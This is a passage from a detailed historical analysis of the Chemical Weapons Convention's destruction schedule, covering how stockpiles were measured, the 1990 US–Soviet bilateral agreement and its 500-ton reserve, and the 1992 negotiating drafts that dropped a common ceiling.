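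An empty shell has no agent to weigh, but its volume shows how much it could carry. In a hypothetical example, a thousand three-litre shells count as three cubic metres, the same as ten 300-litre spray tanks. Counting equipment by the item is cruder, since the largest machine counts the same as the smallest.

Because each state has to meet its percentages separately in each category, the Convention needs no common unit for comparing phosgene, sarin and empty shells. The separate percentages also prevent a state from substituting destruction in one category for destruction in another. Suppose the state with 4,000 tons of nerve agent and 6,000 of mustard also has 5,000 tons of phosgene, which is not a Schedule 1 chemical. If it had to destroy half of its total weight, 7,500 tons, it could destroy all the phosgene and 2,500 tons of mustard without touching its nerve agent. Under the category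 system, destroying phosgene does not count towards Category 1, where the state still has to destroy 5,000 tons to reach half.

But the categories don't address the comparison that China and Belgium had worked so hard on. Sulphur mustards are on Schedule 1, so mustard is in Category 1 along with sarin and VX. The 1989 guidelines for the list help explain this, because they covered highly toxic chemicals that pose a particular risk, but also other chemicals that states had stockpiled as weapons or that have little other use. These are sensible reasons for watching a chemical closely, but they don't make a ton of it equivalent to a ton of anything else on the list. Mongolia's distinction between filled munitions and bulk agent also disappeared, so a ton of VX in shells counts the same as a ton of mustard in a tank.

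### The missing unit for Category 1

The Convention names no comparison factor for Category 1, although that category contains the most dangerous weapons. It requires states to destroy certain percentages "of the Category 1 chemical weapons" but, read literally, does not specify whether to measure these in tons or shells.

The evidence points to tons of chemical. The 1989 working paper on the order of destruction named agent tons as the comparison factor for Category 1. In the adopted text, the rule for binary weapons converts their ingredients into tonnes of toxic product "for the purposes of the order of destruction", which would be pointless if states measured the rest of the category in some other way. Officials have also reported progress by weight. According to a United Nations document of 2019, states had destroyed 97.26 per cent of declared chemical weapons, or 70,493.60 tons, by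 30 September of that year. (That figure is for declared chemical weapons in general and is not broken down by category.)

A filled shell therefore counts for the weight of its contents, although its owner must also make the shell unusable. For a mixture, the Convention requires the state to declare the percentage of each chemical and classify the whole mixture by its most toxic one, so a state can't move nerve agent out of Category 1 by diluting it with a less toxic chemical. States must also declare the purity of bulk chemicals, if they know it. But the order of destruction doesn't adjust for purity, so a ton of badly degraded mustard apparently counts as much as a fresh ton.

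### Counting a weapon that is not yet toxic

Binary weapons posed a different problem because they contain no nerve agent to weigh until the munition is on its way to the target. According to an earlier negotiating paper in the United Nations archive, one can hardly call a substance a precursor, meaning an ingredient of a toxic chemical, without knowing the final product.

The Convention counts a binary weapon by the weight of toxic product its key component would yield if the reaction worked perfectly. Each state declares which ingredient is the key component. In the American binary sarin shell, it was methylphosphonic difluoride, which reacts with isopropyl alcohol. One molecule of the difluoride gives one molecule of sarin. The difluoride has a molecular weight of about 100 and sarin about 140, so one ton of difluoride counts as 1.4 tons of sarin.

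If a state has 1,000 tons of VX and 1,000 tons of difluoride, its declared baseline is 2,400 tons, because the weight of the difluoride is multiplied by 1.4. Destroying all the difluoride would count as destroying 58 per cent of the baseline, compared with 50 per cent if the difluoride counted at its own weight. The factor would make no difference to a state with only binary sarin weapons, because it would apply equally to what the state had destroyed and what it had declared.

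The treatment of the other ingredient matters more, because counting both ingredients by weight would let a state get more than a third of the way to its target by burning isopropyl alcohol, a common industrial chemical that it could easily buy again. A ton of difluoride needs about 0.6 tons of the alcohol, which makes up around 37.5 per cent of the combined weight. Under the Convention, the alcohol does not itself count towards the target. A state that has to destroy a given amount of the key component must also destroy the matching amount of the other ingredient, calculated from the actual ratio in that type of munition. It must destroy any declared surplus of the other ingredient within two years of starting destruction operations.

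No shell achieves a perfect reaction, so the rule somewhat overstates how much sarin a binary stockpile could deliver. But it avoids arguments about yields in flight, which inspectors could hardly check without firing the shells.

### What plain weight gained and lost

Weight is easy to check. A state declares how many munitions of each type it has and the nominal weight of chemical in each. Inspectors verify the type, the number and the identity of the chemical. The total weight can then be calculated by multiplying the number of munitions by the nominal weight, without draining every shell.

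Toxicity weighting would have added less work to inspections than its critics implied. Inspectors have to identify each chemical anyway, and with an agreed table of toxicity values they would need only one more multiplication. Doing without the weighting mainly saved work in the negotiations, because delegations no longer had to agree on the table. It probably also saved some work in the bunkers, because once a unit is meant to measure killing power, states will start asking how much active agent is left in a forty-year-old shell, and answering that takes a lot of sampling.

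The drawback was that a state could choose what to destroy first. Mongolia had openly proposed this freedom within each category, and the adopted order of destruction doesn't restrict it. A state can start with old mustard in tanks and leave its VX shells until last. There are good reasons to allow this, since some munitions leak and must be destroyed early, and a plant for one chemical may be ready years before a plant for another. Each state's general plan has to give the types and approximate quantities it will destroy each year, so members of the Executive Council can see well in advance which weapons will be destroyed last. But a plan that meets the required percentages conforms to the order of destruction even if it leaves all the nerve agent to the end.

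This matters most between neighbours with different kinds of stockpile. If one has only nerve agent and the other has the mixed stockpile in the table, both can truthfully report destroying half of their stockpiles when the first has lost half of its killing power and the second may have lost 11 per cent.

The two largest holders, the United States and the Soviet Union, seem to have found weight a tolerable unit. SIPRI reports that in 1990 they agreed to reduce their stockpiles to a common level of 5,000 tonnes each.

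## Starting with the two largest holders: the US–Soviet agreement of 1990

The common level of 5,000 tons grew out of an offer by President George H. W. Bush, who as vice president had presented the American draft convention in Geneva in 1984. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1989, he announced how much of its stockpile the United States was ready to destroy and on what conditions.

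In *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, Bush (1989) proposed that destruction begin before there was a treaty. The United States would destroy more than 80 per cent of its stockpile if the Soviet Union cut its own to an equal level and the two agreed on terms, including inspections. The United States would destroy 98 per cent within the first eight years of a treaty, provided that the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2 per cent by the end of year ten, but only once every country capable of building chemical weapons had signed. Bernauer put this remainder at roughly 500 to 800 agent tons.

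The Soviet Union would have to make deeper cuts to reach an equal level because it had more to begin with, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%* pointed out that day. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, said his government viewed the plan positively but would have to study it further.

Washington would have had to make most of these cuts anyway. Section 1412 of the Defense Authorization Act for 1986 already required it to destroy 80 to 90 per cent of its older weapons by 1997, and some observers said it was making a virtue of necessity. The Pentagon also planned to replace about 20 per cent of the stockpile with new binary weapons, so an 80 per cent cut would have left room for roughly the arsenal it eventually wanted.

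The Soviet counter-offer went further on paper. Both countries would stop production under international inspection, drastically reduce or completely destroy their stockpiles before the convention was concluded, and renounce the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances. But the Soviet Union had already stopped production in 1987, and it had no working destruction plant. Bernauer concludes that neither side had offered anything new. That is a fair assessment of the quantities, but the American condition on the last 2 per cent was new, and it troubled the negotiations for the next twenty months.

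The United States refused to stop production. It also refused to go to zero before a multilateral treaty was in force, arguing that doing so would give other states less reason to join. It even wanted to go on making binary weapons under the convention, up to 2 per cent of its existing stockpile, according to *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990), by Johan Molander, deputy head of the Swedish delegation in Geneva, in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. Molander credits Congress, industry and the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, with pressing the Bush administration into giving up the binary programme. Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, described the result to the Los Angeles Times as a trade in which the United States stopped production and the Soviet Union accepted the 2 per cent reserve.

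### Half by 1999, 5,000 tons by 2002

Bush and Gorbachev signed the agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. The text, in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990), has only ten articles. Under Article III, neither country would produce chemical weapons once the agreement was in force. According to a White House fact sheet (1990), the halt in production would not wait for a global ban.

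Article IV sets the order of destruction. Each country would begin destroying its weapons by the end of 1992, destroy at least 50 per cent of its declared baseline by the end of 1999, and have no more than 5,000 agent tons by the end of 2002. The baseline was the quantity each had declared to the other in December 1989, including any later corrections. The table applies these terms to stockpiles of 30,000 and 40,000 tons, which are close to the declared figures. Its last row gives the further limit that would apply under a multilateral convention.

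| Deadline | Left of 30,000 tons | Left of 40,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 15,000 (50% destroyed) | 20,000 (50% destroyed) |
| End of 2002 | 5,000 (83.3% destroyed) | 5,000 (87.5% destroyed) |
| End of the convention's eighth year | 500 (98.3% destroyed) | 500 (98.75% destroyed) |

Both countries halve their stockpiles by 1999, a proportional reduction that still leaves the larger holder with a third more than the smaller one. They then come down to an equal level over the next three years. West Germany and Italy had proposed in 1988 that large holders first come down to a common level, and the two largest holders had now agreed to do so between themselves, but more slowly.

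The agreement required the fastest destruction at the end. If both countries started at the beginning of 1993 and worked evenly towards the 1999 deadline, the smaller holder would destroy about 2,143 tons a year and the larger one about 2,857. From 2000 to 2002 they would have to destroy 3,333 and 5,000 tons a year. This suited countries that still had to build most of their plants and learn to run them. But any delay in the 1990s would have added to the work of the final years, when the required rate was already highest.

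The agreement did not divide weapons into categories, so every ton of agent counted the same. In August 1990 Soviet military officials said that 10,000 of their 40,000 tons dated from before or during the Second World War and had no military value, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. The Soviet Union could therefore have met half of its 1999 target by destroying these weapons, but the other half would have had to come from its nerve agents.

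Several smaller provisions dealt with ways of keeping a capability while reducing the tonnage. Each country had to destroy the shells and containers it emptied. By the end of 2002, its other empty munitions could hold no more than the volume of bulk agent it had left, so it couldn't keep a large stock of shells ready for a future supply of gas. It could have no more than eight storage sites by then. (This would have been easy for the Soviet Union, since one of its generals said in September 1990 that it had exactly eight, all in Russia.)

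Each November the two countries would exchange plans for the coming year, covering the location, type and quantity of the weapons to be destroyed, and each April they would report on the previous year. Inspectors from the other country would be present continuously at every destruction plant and could visit each storage site once a year.

### When one side falls behind

In 1990 both governments knew that the Soviet Union might not start destroying its weapons on time. Its only destruction plant was closed, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow opposed a firm schedule for that reason. The agreement set firm dates anyway, and included provisions for a party that could not meet them.

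Article IV(4) provided the earliest warning. A country that found it could not destroy at least 1,000 agent tons during 1995, or during any later year, had to notify the other as soon as possible. The threshold was very low: a country destroying exactly 1,000 tons a year would destroy only 8,000 tons from 1995 to 2002, and would need 35 years to go from 40,000 tons to 5,000. The rule could identify a programme that had barely started, but a country could meet the threshold every year and still miss both main deadlines.

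Under Article IV(10), a country with a problem that would prevent it from meeting the required levels had to notify the other immediately and explain the problem in full. The two would then consult on how to solve it. In the meantime, the other country would "under no circumstances" have to destroy its weapons faster than the first.

Suppose the larger holder destroys only 500 tons a year from 1993 to 1999, or 3,500 tons in total, and so has 36,500 tons left at the end of 1999. If the smaller holder keeps to the original schedule, it has 15,000 tons left by then, and the larger holder has nearly two and a half times as much. Under Article IV(10), the smaller holder can also slow down to 500 tons a year. It then has 26,500 tons left, and the gap is still 10,000 tons.

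The agreement did not define "rate". If the two countries had compared percentages instead of tons, the smaller holder could have stopped after destroying 2,625 tons, since the larger one had destroyed only 8.75 per cent of its stockpile. Under either definition, neither country had to disarm alone, so the schedule came about as close to guaranteeing undiminished security as a two-party schedule can.

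But the guarantee covered only those two countries. If one programme had run into trouble and the other had slowed down in response, a neighbour worried about both arsenals would have faced two large stockpiles for longer. France's plan of 1985, with its gates between stages, had the same weakness. Article IV(10) was less rigid, because it allowed the faster country to slow down without forcing it to. Even if the clause had released the United States from its promise to the Soviet Union, the country would have had to keep destroying its older weapons for as long as US law required.

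A country in difficulty was still bound by its deadlines, but Article IV set no penalty for missing them. The only risk was that the other side would stop its own reductions. That might have mattered to a government worried about the other side's chemical weapons, but it would hardly have swayed one that had run out of money.

### Five hundred tons and a veto

Under Article VI, both countries would reduce their stockpiles to 500 agent tons by the end of the eighth year after a multilateral convention entered into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, so the deadline would have been April 2005. The two stockpiles would then have been equal and fairly close to those of small holders. Under the ninths rule, a state that started with 1,000 tons would have had 222 left by then.

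A stockpile of 500 tons, half the French threshold of 1,000 tons, would not have been much of a threat or much of a deterrent, though deterrence was one of the reasons for keeping it. The Los Angeles Times gave another measure, one ton of agent for each mile of battle front. By that measure, 500 tons would have been enough for one attack along 500 miles, so the stockpile might have been significant in a small war.

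The United States and the Soviet Union undertook to propose that a special conference of the convention's members meet at the end of year eight and decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the last 500 tons over the next two years. This was looser than Bush's condition of 1989, under which a single absent country could have kept the weapons in existence indefinitely. The conference could also decide that a particular country's absence didn't matter without having to agree on a list of states "capable" of making chemical weapons. Bernauer had asked how anyone would define such a state, and the Los Angeles Times reported that virtually any insecticide plant could produce the agents.

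The voting rule was in a separate agreed statement. A decision to go to zero needed a majority of the states attending. That majority had to include every attending state that had met three conditions:

- It had declared in writing to the Conference on Disarmament, officially and publicly, before 31 December 1991, that it possessed chemical weapons.
- It had signed the convention within 30 days of its opening for signature.
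- It had become a party no later than a year after entry into force.

The rule in effect gave the United States and the Soviet Union a veto each, though the statement does not use the word. If 100 states attended and 99 voted to destroy the remaining weapons, either country could defeat the decision alone, provided it had met the conditions. Because the last weapons would be destroyed only after a positive decision, a deadlock would have left both countries with their 500 tons. Neither could block a decision by staying away, since the rule counted only the states that attended.

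When Molander wrote in December 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union were still the only states that had formally declared that they had chemical weapons. Another holder could have obtained the same veto by declaring its weapons before the end of 1991 and joining promptly. This gave secret holders some reason to come forward, but it also rewarded them for having chemical weapons, since a state that had never had any could not qualify.

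### Objections in Geneva

The United States sent the agreement to the Conference on Disarmament in a letter dated 12 June, according to a UN (1990) catalogue record. Part of the agreement succeeded there, and within about two months the rolling text had a complete order of destruction for the first time, which Molander describes as an adaptation of the bilateral agreement for all states. Molander, a Swedish diplomat, adds that the bilateral agreement itself drew on work done in Geneva in 1987 under a Swedish chairman. He also valued the binding promise not to produce chemical weapons, and he called the agreement historic for the mutual confidence it showed, since the two countries had left its verification to be worked out later.

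Molander reports, however, that the proposal for a special conference met an "indignant outcry" from the non-aligned states and "sullen, silent despair among most allies" of the two powers. He objected mainly that the proposal discriminated. States without chemical weapons would give up the option of acquiring them from the start, while those with weapons could decide years later whether to finish destroying theirs. He also thought that it exaggerated the value of chemical weapons to national security and so might encourage other states to acquire them.

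India's delegate told the Conference on 21 August 1990 that the proposed pause would have the opposite of its intended effect, because states might hesitate to join a convention that had an uncertain future and did not protect them from the beginning. If participation needed to be assessed, he said, all the members should do it on an equal footing when the convention entered into force.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, summarized the arguments for and against the reserve in *Arms Control* (1991). The United States wanted to be able to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack and to give other countries an incentive to negotiate seriously. Other Western members believed the reserve would discourage early agreement. Developing countries concluded that the convention would deny them a significant weapon while allowing the United States and others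 to keep it.

The reserve could have brought reluctant states into the convention only if they cared a good deal about the last 500 American tons. The GAO's account of the holdouts suggests that they had other concerns. US officials and intelligence reports said that some states would not ratify as long as a neighbour had nuclear weapons, particularly in the Middle East, where some governments regarded their chemical weapons as a deterrent to Israel. Destroying 500 tons in Utah or Kentucky would not have changed that. India seems to have had the stronger argument, since the reserve offered little to the most reluctant states and gave all the others a reason to doubt the convention.

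The Soviet position was also somewhat ironic, because the Soviet Union had opposed France's security stock in the late 1980s and now supported a smaller one for itself and the United States. The French plan would at least have let every party keep a stock, and it required all of them to destroy their stocks in years nine and ten. The United States and the Soviet Union might never have destroyed theirs.

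Molander suggested keeping the review but dropping the veto. The review would start at the beginning of year six, when members would already know how destruction and inspections were going, and would cover destruction, inspections and participation. Members would decide by consensus or, if they couldn't reach one, by a qualified majority. He expected that destruction programmes might well be late by then because of technical trouble or local opposition, and the review could extend the destruction period if necessary. This would have treated possessors and other states alike. But it would also have let a majority settle questions that the two powers clearly wanted to control themselves, which is probably why it had little appeal for them.

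Molander thought that the dispute over the last 2 per cent had soured the negotiations, together with Washington's long failure to give its delegates instructions on several other issues. Many non-aligned countries refused even to discuss the additional inspections of the chemical industry that Western countries badly wanted. He could not tell how much of this was retaliation and how much was genuine dislike of more inspections.

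### Why the agreement never entered into force

The agreement would take effect only after both legislatures had approved it and the two governments had exchanged documents accepting it. Because it was not a formal treaty, it needed a simple majority in each house of Congress, and the Los Angeles Times said it was certain to pass. But the administration did not want to submit it until the inspection procedures were ready.

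Article V described what inspectors could visit but left the detailed rules to a separate document, which the parties were to work to complete by 31 December 1990. Negotiators met in Geneva in August and in New York in October and November, and reported progress, but they missed the deadline. By September 1991, according to the GAO, they had settled the technical aspects but still disagreed about what to do with the old production plants. The Soviet Union wanted to convert its plants to civilian use instead of destroying them, although in 1988 it had joined the United States in proposing the opposite rule in Geneva, which the other delegations had accepted.

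Destruction was an even larger problem. A senior Soviet officer said in August 1990 that the programme would cost about 3 billion roubles, and the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, was still considering five plans. Officials also disclosed that the Soviet Union had destroyed about 438 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1970. To halve its stockpile on time, it would have needed to destroy more than six times that total every year.

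American experts who visited in 1990 and 1991 concluded that the country could not do this without a massive infusion of technology and money. A year later the Soviet government had still not chosen any sites or approved any funds. An official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the GAO that construction would take 24 to 30 months once the Soviets had chosen a site. The agreement called for destruction to begin by the end of 1992, but even if Moscow had picked a site on 30 September 1991, the day the report appeared, the plant would not have been ready before autumn 1993. The same official believed the two governments should agree on a new timetable before asking their legislatures to approve the old one.

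Then the Soviet Union broke up, and the negotiations in Geneva overtook the bilateral ones. Baker Spring (1996), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that the agreement had not entered into force by April 1996. He blamed the turmoil in the Soviet Union, but also noted that both governments expected a convention that would ban the weapons entirely and have its own inspections. Spring opposed the Convention, so he had no reason to present it as a good substitute for the agreement. Later that year Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the US government that the bilateral agreement had outlived its usefulness.

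By then Russia had a reasonable case for dropping the agreement as a schedule. Its Article VIII gave the multilateral convention precedence wherever the two conflicted, so the convention's duty to destroy everything within ten years would have overridden the agreement's permission to keep 500 tons. But the agreement also provided for each country to inspect the other's plants, in addition to any international inspection. Without it, both would have to rely on the OPCW and any other arrangements they could make with each other.

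### Bush drops the 2 per cent condition

On 14 August 1990, as US forces arrived in Saudi Arabia during the crisis over Kuwait, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney said he could imagine no circumstances in which the United States would choose to use its chemical weapons. Two days later Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States must keep the option of retaliating in kind for as long as it had chemical weapons. The two statements are compatible, since a government may want a deterrent it doesn't expect to use. But Cheney's statement made it harder to argue that the reserve was worth the trouble it was causing.

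In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, issued on 13 May 1991, after the war, Bush (1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its entire stockpile within ten years of the convention's entry into force. Once the convention was in force, the United States would also give up using chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. Bush said the United States would propose the same obligations for every other state.

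He also proposed a new way to bring in reluctant states. Members would refuse to trade in materials related to chemical weapons with countries that stayed outside. This was more practical pressure than the 2 per cent reserve, because it would penalize the country that refused to join. It would also let members complete their own disarmament in the meantime.

Officials admitted that the old position had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. The newspaper reported that many people saw the change as a lesson of the Gulf War, in which conventional firepower had seemed more than adequate against an enemy with chemical weapons. But Iraq never used those weapons, which weakens the war as evidence that conventional firepower is enough. Admiral David Jeremiah, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought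 Iraq might not have had time to move them out of central storage. In August 1990 the press had also reported, citing unnamed American officials, that Washington had privately warned Iraq it might answer a gas attack with nuclear weapons. If that warning had any effect, the war showed at most that the United States could do without a chemical deterrent when it had a nuclear one.

Spring disagreed with Bush, calling the decision a unilateral concession. He argued that states that kept chemical weapons would have an advantage over an America without them, which would then have to rely more on nuclear threats. This is a serious argument for keeping a chemical arsenal, but a weak one for the plan Bush had given up, under which the United States would have destroyed 98 per cent of its weapons and relied on the last 500 tons.

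The Soviet Union, the only other country that had supported the reserve, readily agreed to drop it. The two largest holders now accepted the same final deadline as everyone else, and they would have to destroy their entire stockpiles even if some states with chemical weapons never joined the convention.

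## Applying the Convention's schedule of categories and percentages

After all holders accepted the same final deadline, negotiators still had to settle how much each would destroy before it. The rules are in paragraphs 15 to 19 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, which gives practical instructions for destruction and inspection. Paragraph 15 contains the four considerations and the sentence on levelling out. Paragraphs 16 to 19 contain the dates and quantities, and an official planning a national programme could apply them without reading paragraph 15.

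### A planner's calendar

The final deadlines run from 29 April 1997, when the Convention took effect, even for states that joined later. Year two therefore ended in April 1999 and year ten in April 2007.

An original member had 30 days to declare its stockpile and submit a general plan for destroying it. Under the OPCW's published text, the plan also had to cover training, safety and emission standards, costs, and anything that might delay the programme. By the same date, the member had to stop all movement of weapons at its storage sites except removal for destruction. It then had to send the Technical Secretariat a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year of destruction began, and a report within 60 days after it ended.

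The planner must next sort the weapons into categories. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary from before the treaty took effect, helps with the less obvious cases. Nerve agent belongs in Category 1 whether it is in a shell or a bulk container, and so do the components of filled shells. Equipment for filling shells goes in Category 3. A weapon based on an unlisted chemical can also change category if members add that chemical to Schedule 1 after a state has declared the weapon.

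A state must begin destroying its Category 2 and 3 weapons within a year of the Convention taking effect for it and finish by the end of year five, in equal annual steps. If it starts on the last permitted day, it has four years left. A state with 4,000 tons of phosgene, and empty shells that could hold 400 cubic metres, would then have to destroy 1,000 tons of phosgene and 100 cubic metres of shell capacity a year. According to the US commentary, the deadline is earlier than for Category 1 because these weapons are technically easier to destroy.

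Category 1 has four phases:

- **Phase 1:** the state finishes testing its first destruction plant by the end of year two and destroys at least 1 per cent of its Category 1 weapons by the end of year three.
- **Phase 2:** it has destroyed at least 20 per cent by the end of year five.
- **Phase 3:** it has destroyed at least 45 per cent by the end of year seven.
- **Phase 4:** it has destroyed everything by the end of year ten.

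A state must begin destruction within two years of the Convention taking effect for it. Paragraphs 18 and 19 add the rule for binary weapons and extend it to weapons with more than two components.

Because Category 1 requires so little destruction in the first three years, most of the early confidence-building has to come from destroying the phosgene and the empty shells, which is possible only for a state that has some. A state with nothing but filled nerve-agent shells can show its neighbours a tested plant after two years and the destruction of 1 per cent of its stockpile after three.

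According to the US commentary, weapons destroyed before the Convention took effect also do not count towards the first 1 per cent. The same must be true of the later percentages, because each state's declared baseline includes only the weapons it still has. Suppose a state with 40,000 tons destroys 5,000 of them early. It then declares 35,000 tons and has to destroy another 7,000 by the end of year five, for a total of 12,000. If it had waited, 8,000 would have been enough. The rule is hard to avoid because inspectors can't verify destruction that took place before they arrived.

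### Two stockpiles under the same percentages

The table applies the Category 1 deadlines to two of the imaginary states from earlier, which have 40,000 and 1,000 tons, assuming all their weapons are in that category. The last column gives the larger state's annual workload if it starts at the end of year two, does only the minimum, and spreads the work evenly between deadlines.

| Deadline | Minimum destroyed | Most left of 40,000 tons | Most left of 1,000 tons | Larger state's tons per year |
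|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 3 (April 2000) | 1% | 39,600 | 990 | 400 |
| End of year 5 (April 2002) | 20% | 32,000 | 800 | 3,800 |
| End of year 7 (April 2004) | 45% | 22,000 | 550 | 5,000 |
| End of year 10 (April 2007) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 7,333 |

The schedule leaves 55 per cent of the work to the last three years. This suits states that are gaining experience gradually, but a state that does only the minimum must then work almost twice as fast as it did in years four and five, and will probably need more plants to do so.

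The intermediate deadlines constrain only a programme that is already behind a steady pace, so a sensible planner would aim to exceed the percentages they require. A state that destroyed 5,000 tons a year from the end of year two would have destroyed 15,000 tons by the end of year five and 25,000 by the end of year seven, both well above the minimum, and would finish exactly on time.

The intermediate deadlines also stop too early to reveal every programme that will miss the final one. If the larger state reaches 45 per cent on time and continues at 5,000 tons a year, it will have met every intermediate deadline but still have 7,000 tons left at the end of year ten. Its annual reports would show earlier that it was destroying its stockpile too slowly.

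This schedule benefits the small state by letting it keep 550 tons until the final phase, whereas the ninths rule would have left it with 222 tons at the end of year eight. The drawback is that its neighbour may also keep far more. The ninths rule would have cut the neighbour's 40,000 tons to 22,222 by the end of year five, and the Convention allows it two more years to reach about the same quantity. Both schedules reduce stockpiles proportionally, so at every deadline before the last, the larger state may still have 40 times as much as the smaller one.

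### How the common ceiling disappeared

As late as 20 January 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's rolling text had a different rule. Each possessor state would start destroying its Category 1 weapons within a year and continue in equal annual steps until the end of year eight. By then it could have no more than 500 tonnes, or 20 per cent of what it had declared, whichever was less. It would destroy the remainder in two equal steps. The draft introduced these requirements with the words "taking into account the principle of levelling out", so the phrase had a specific meaning at that point.

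The 500-tonne limit matched the level that the United States and the Soviet Union had set for themselves in 1990. The 20 per cent limit applied to any state that started with less than 2,500 tonnes. Without it, a state with 500 tonnes could have kept its whole arsenal for eight years.

This combined equal-level and proportional reduction. The large holders would all have come down to the same quantity, while the small holders' stockpiles would have stayed in the same ratios to one another. The table compares it with the schedule that replaced it. The figures for the January draft are based on the assumption that both states begin at the end of year one.

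| End of year | Tons left under the January draft | Most left under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28,714 / 771 | 39,600 / 990 |
| 5 | 17,429 / 543 | 32,000 / 800 |
| 7 | 6,143 / 314 | 22,000 / 550 |
| 8 | 500 / 200 | 22,000 / 550 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Under the January draft, the larger state's stockpile would have fallen from 40 times the smaller one's to two and a half times. Almost all of this change would have come late, since the ratio would still have been about 20 at the end of year seven. This would hardly have satisfied France, which had complained for years that levelling out came too late in the transition. But even before the ceiling applied, the small state would have faced a much smaller arsenal than under the Convention.

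The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), issued on 22 June, no longer contained the ceiling. It had the four phases and the percentages that the Convention has now, and it gave states two years to start on Category 1, up from one. It also left out the January draft's statement that agent tonnes were the comparison factor for Category 1, which is why the unit is missing from the Convention. The general sentence about levelling out stayed, with no rule attached to it.

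According to the Conference on Disarmament's committee report of August 1992, Pierre Canonne of France and Amir Saghafinia of Iran first led the consultations on destruction. On 9 June the committee put Ambassador Garcia Moritan of Argentina in charge of negotiating the articles on stockpiles and production plants. The "main advocates" on these articles were Serguei Kisselev of Russia and Robert Mikulak of the United States, so officials from the two countries with the most to destroy took a leading part in arguing over the final terms.

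The French foreign ministry gave a reason for the change in its reply to a question from the deputy François Rochebloine, which appeared in July 1992. In the Assemblée nationale's *Armes chimiques*, the ministry wrote that the negotiators had taken account of Russia's difficulty in destroying its stocks within the periods originally planned, and of its concerns about cost. The figures fit this explanation. Under the January draft, a state with 40,000 tons that began at the end of year one would have had to destroy about 5,643 tons a year from the start. The June draft required 400 tons in three years, which Russia might manage, since the Soviet Union had destroyed about that much in the two decades before 1990.

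The ceiling may also have been dropped because it lost its purpose in 1991, when the two powers gave up their plan to pause at 500 tons. Russia's difficulties are the more likely cause, because the ceiling was still in the draft eight months after Bush abandoned the reserve. Both explanations could be true, since it must have been easier to give up a common level that neither of the largest holders needed any more.

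### A safeguard that lasted one summer

The June draft also allowed a possessor state to propose lower percentages for itself, within 120 days of the Convention taking effect, if exceptional circumstances prevented it from meeting the normal ones. If the Executive Council approved, the other possessor states would not have to destroy their weapons faster than the state that asked. The 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause, and the draft extended the idea to every possessor state.

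As in 1990, the draft did not define the rate. Suppose the Council let the 40,000-ton state destroy 10 per cent by the end of year five instead of 20. If rates meant percentages, the 1,000-ton state could also stop at 10 per cent and keep 900 tons. If they meant tons, the concession would not help the smaller state, because the larger one would still be destroying 4,000 tons, four times the smaller state's stockpile.

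More seriously, under both the clause and France's 1985 plan, one state in difficulty could have slowed destruction everywhere. Each delay would have left states without chemical weapons worse off and given them nothing in return.

The Conference on Disarmament's revised draft of 10 August kept the right to propose lower percentages but dropped the June draft's sentence about the other states, and the Convention doesn't include it either. A possessor state therefore has to keep to its own schedule even if the Council has let a hostile neighbour go more slowly. Dropping the sentence was probably right for the treaty as a whole, since it stopped delays from spreading. But it was the last provision on stockpiles that tied one state's pace to another's, so a state with a small stockpile lost its last protection against disarming ahead of its neighbour.

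### What governments thought of their own security

In the same reply, the French foreign ministry called destruction a crucial point and told Rochebloine that France's security interests had been preserved, but did not explain how. In 1985 France had wanted the large holders to reach parity by about the fifth year, and the Convention never requires parity before all stocks are destroyed. By 1989, however, France was no longer relying on the order of destruction alone, so the ministry's answer is defensible by that later standard. Still, the ministry was judging a treaty that its own government had done much to shape and was about to host the signing ceremony for.

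France made a similar argument in a statement in the Conference on Disarmament's August report. It stressed that every possessor had to finish destruction within ten years and described any extension as exceptional and subject to stronger verification. Seventeen other delegations, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, associated themselves with its position. The committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, also presented the rules on destruction as a balance between states with chemical weapons and states without them.

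China disagreed, telling the committee that the order of destruction, the provisions for extending it and the permission to convert some production plants were "detrimental to the security of non-chemical weapon States". China described itself as such a state and as a victim of foreign chemical weapons. Its objection has some force, because a country without chemical weapons gains little from ratios between other countries' stockpiles and cares mainly about how many tons remain and for how long. The change from the January draft to the June draft was therefore bad for such a country on both counts. But without a treaty, neither superpower would have had any multilateral obligation to destroy anything, so China's complaint was a better argument for a faster schedule than for rejecting the Convention.

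Iran, which had suffered more from chemical weapons in the 1980s than any other country at the table, wanted states to destroy the most lethal ones first. It thought that, with possible extensions, the world would be living with chemical weapons for another two decades, and that starting with the deadliest would at least have made up for some of this. In Iran's view, the negotiators had never given the idea the attention it deserved. The old difficulty remained, since a small state with only nerve agents would have disarmed completely while a larger neighbour still had mustard. But the final text has no equal levels to protect that small state anyway, which makes this a weaker reason for rejecting Iran's proposal than it had been in the 1980s. (Iran acknowledged that its own delegate, Saghafinia, had helped to find the compromise, though in an independent capacity.)

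Egypt asked how the treaty would protect a member if another member or an outsider used or threatened to use chemical weapons against it before all stockpiles were gone. It said the right to request assistance was not enough and asked for full security assurances. No order of destruction could provide these. Even the January draft would have left the largest holder with thousands of tons for seven years, and a state with no weapons of its own would have needed outside help throughout.

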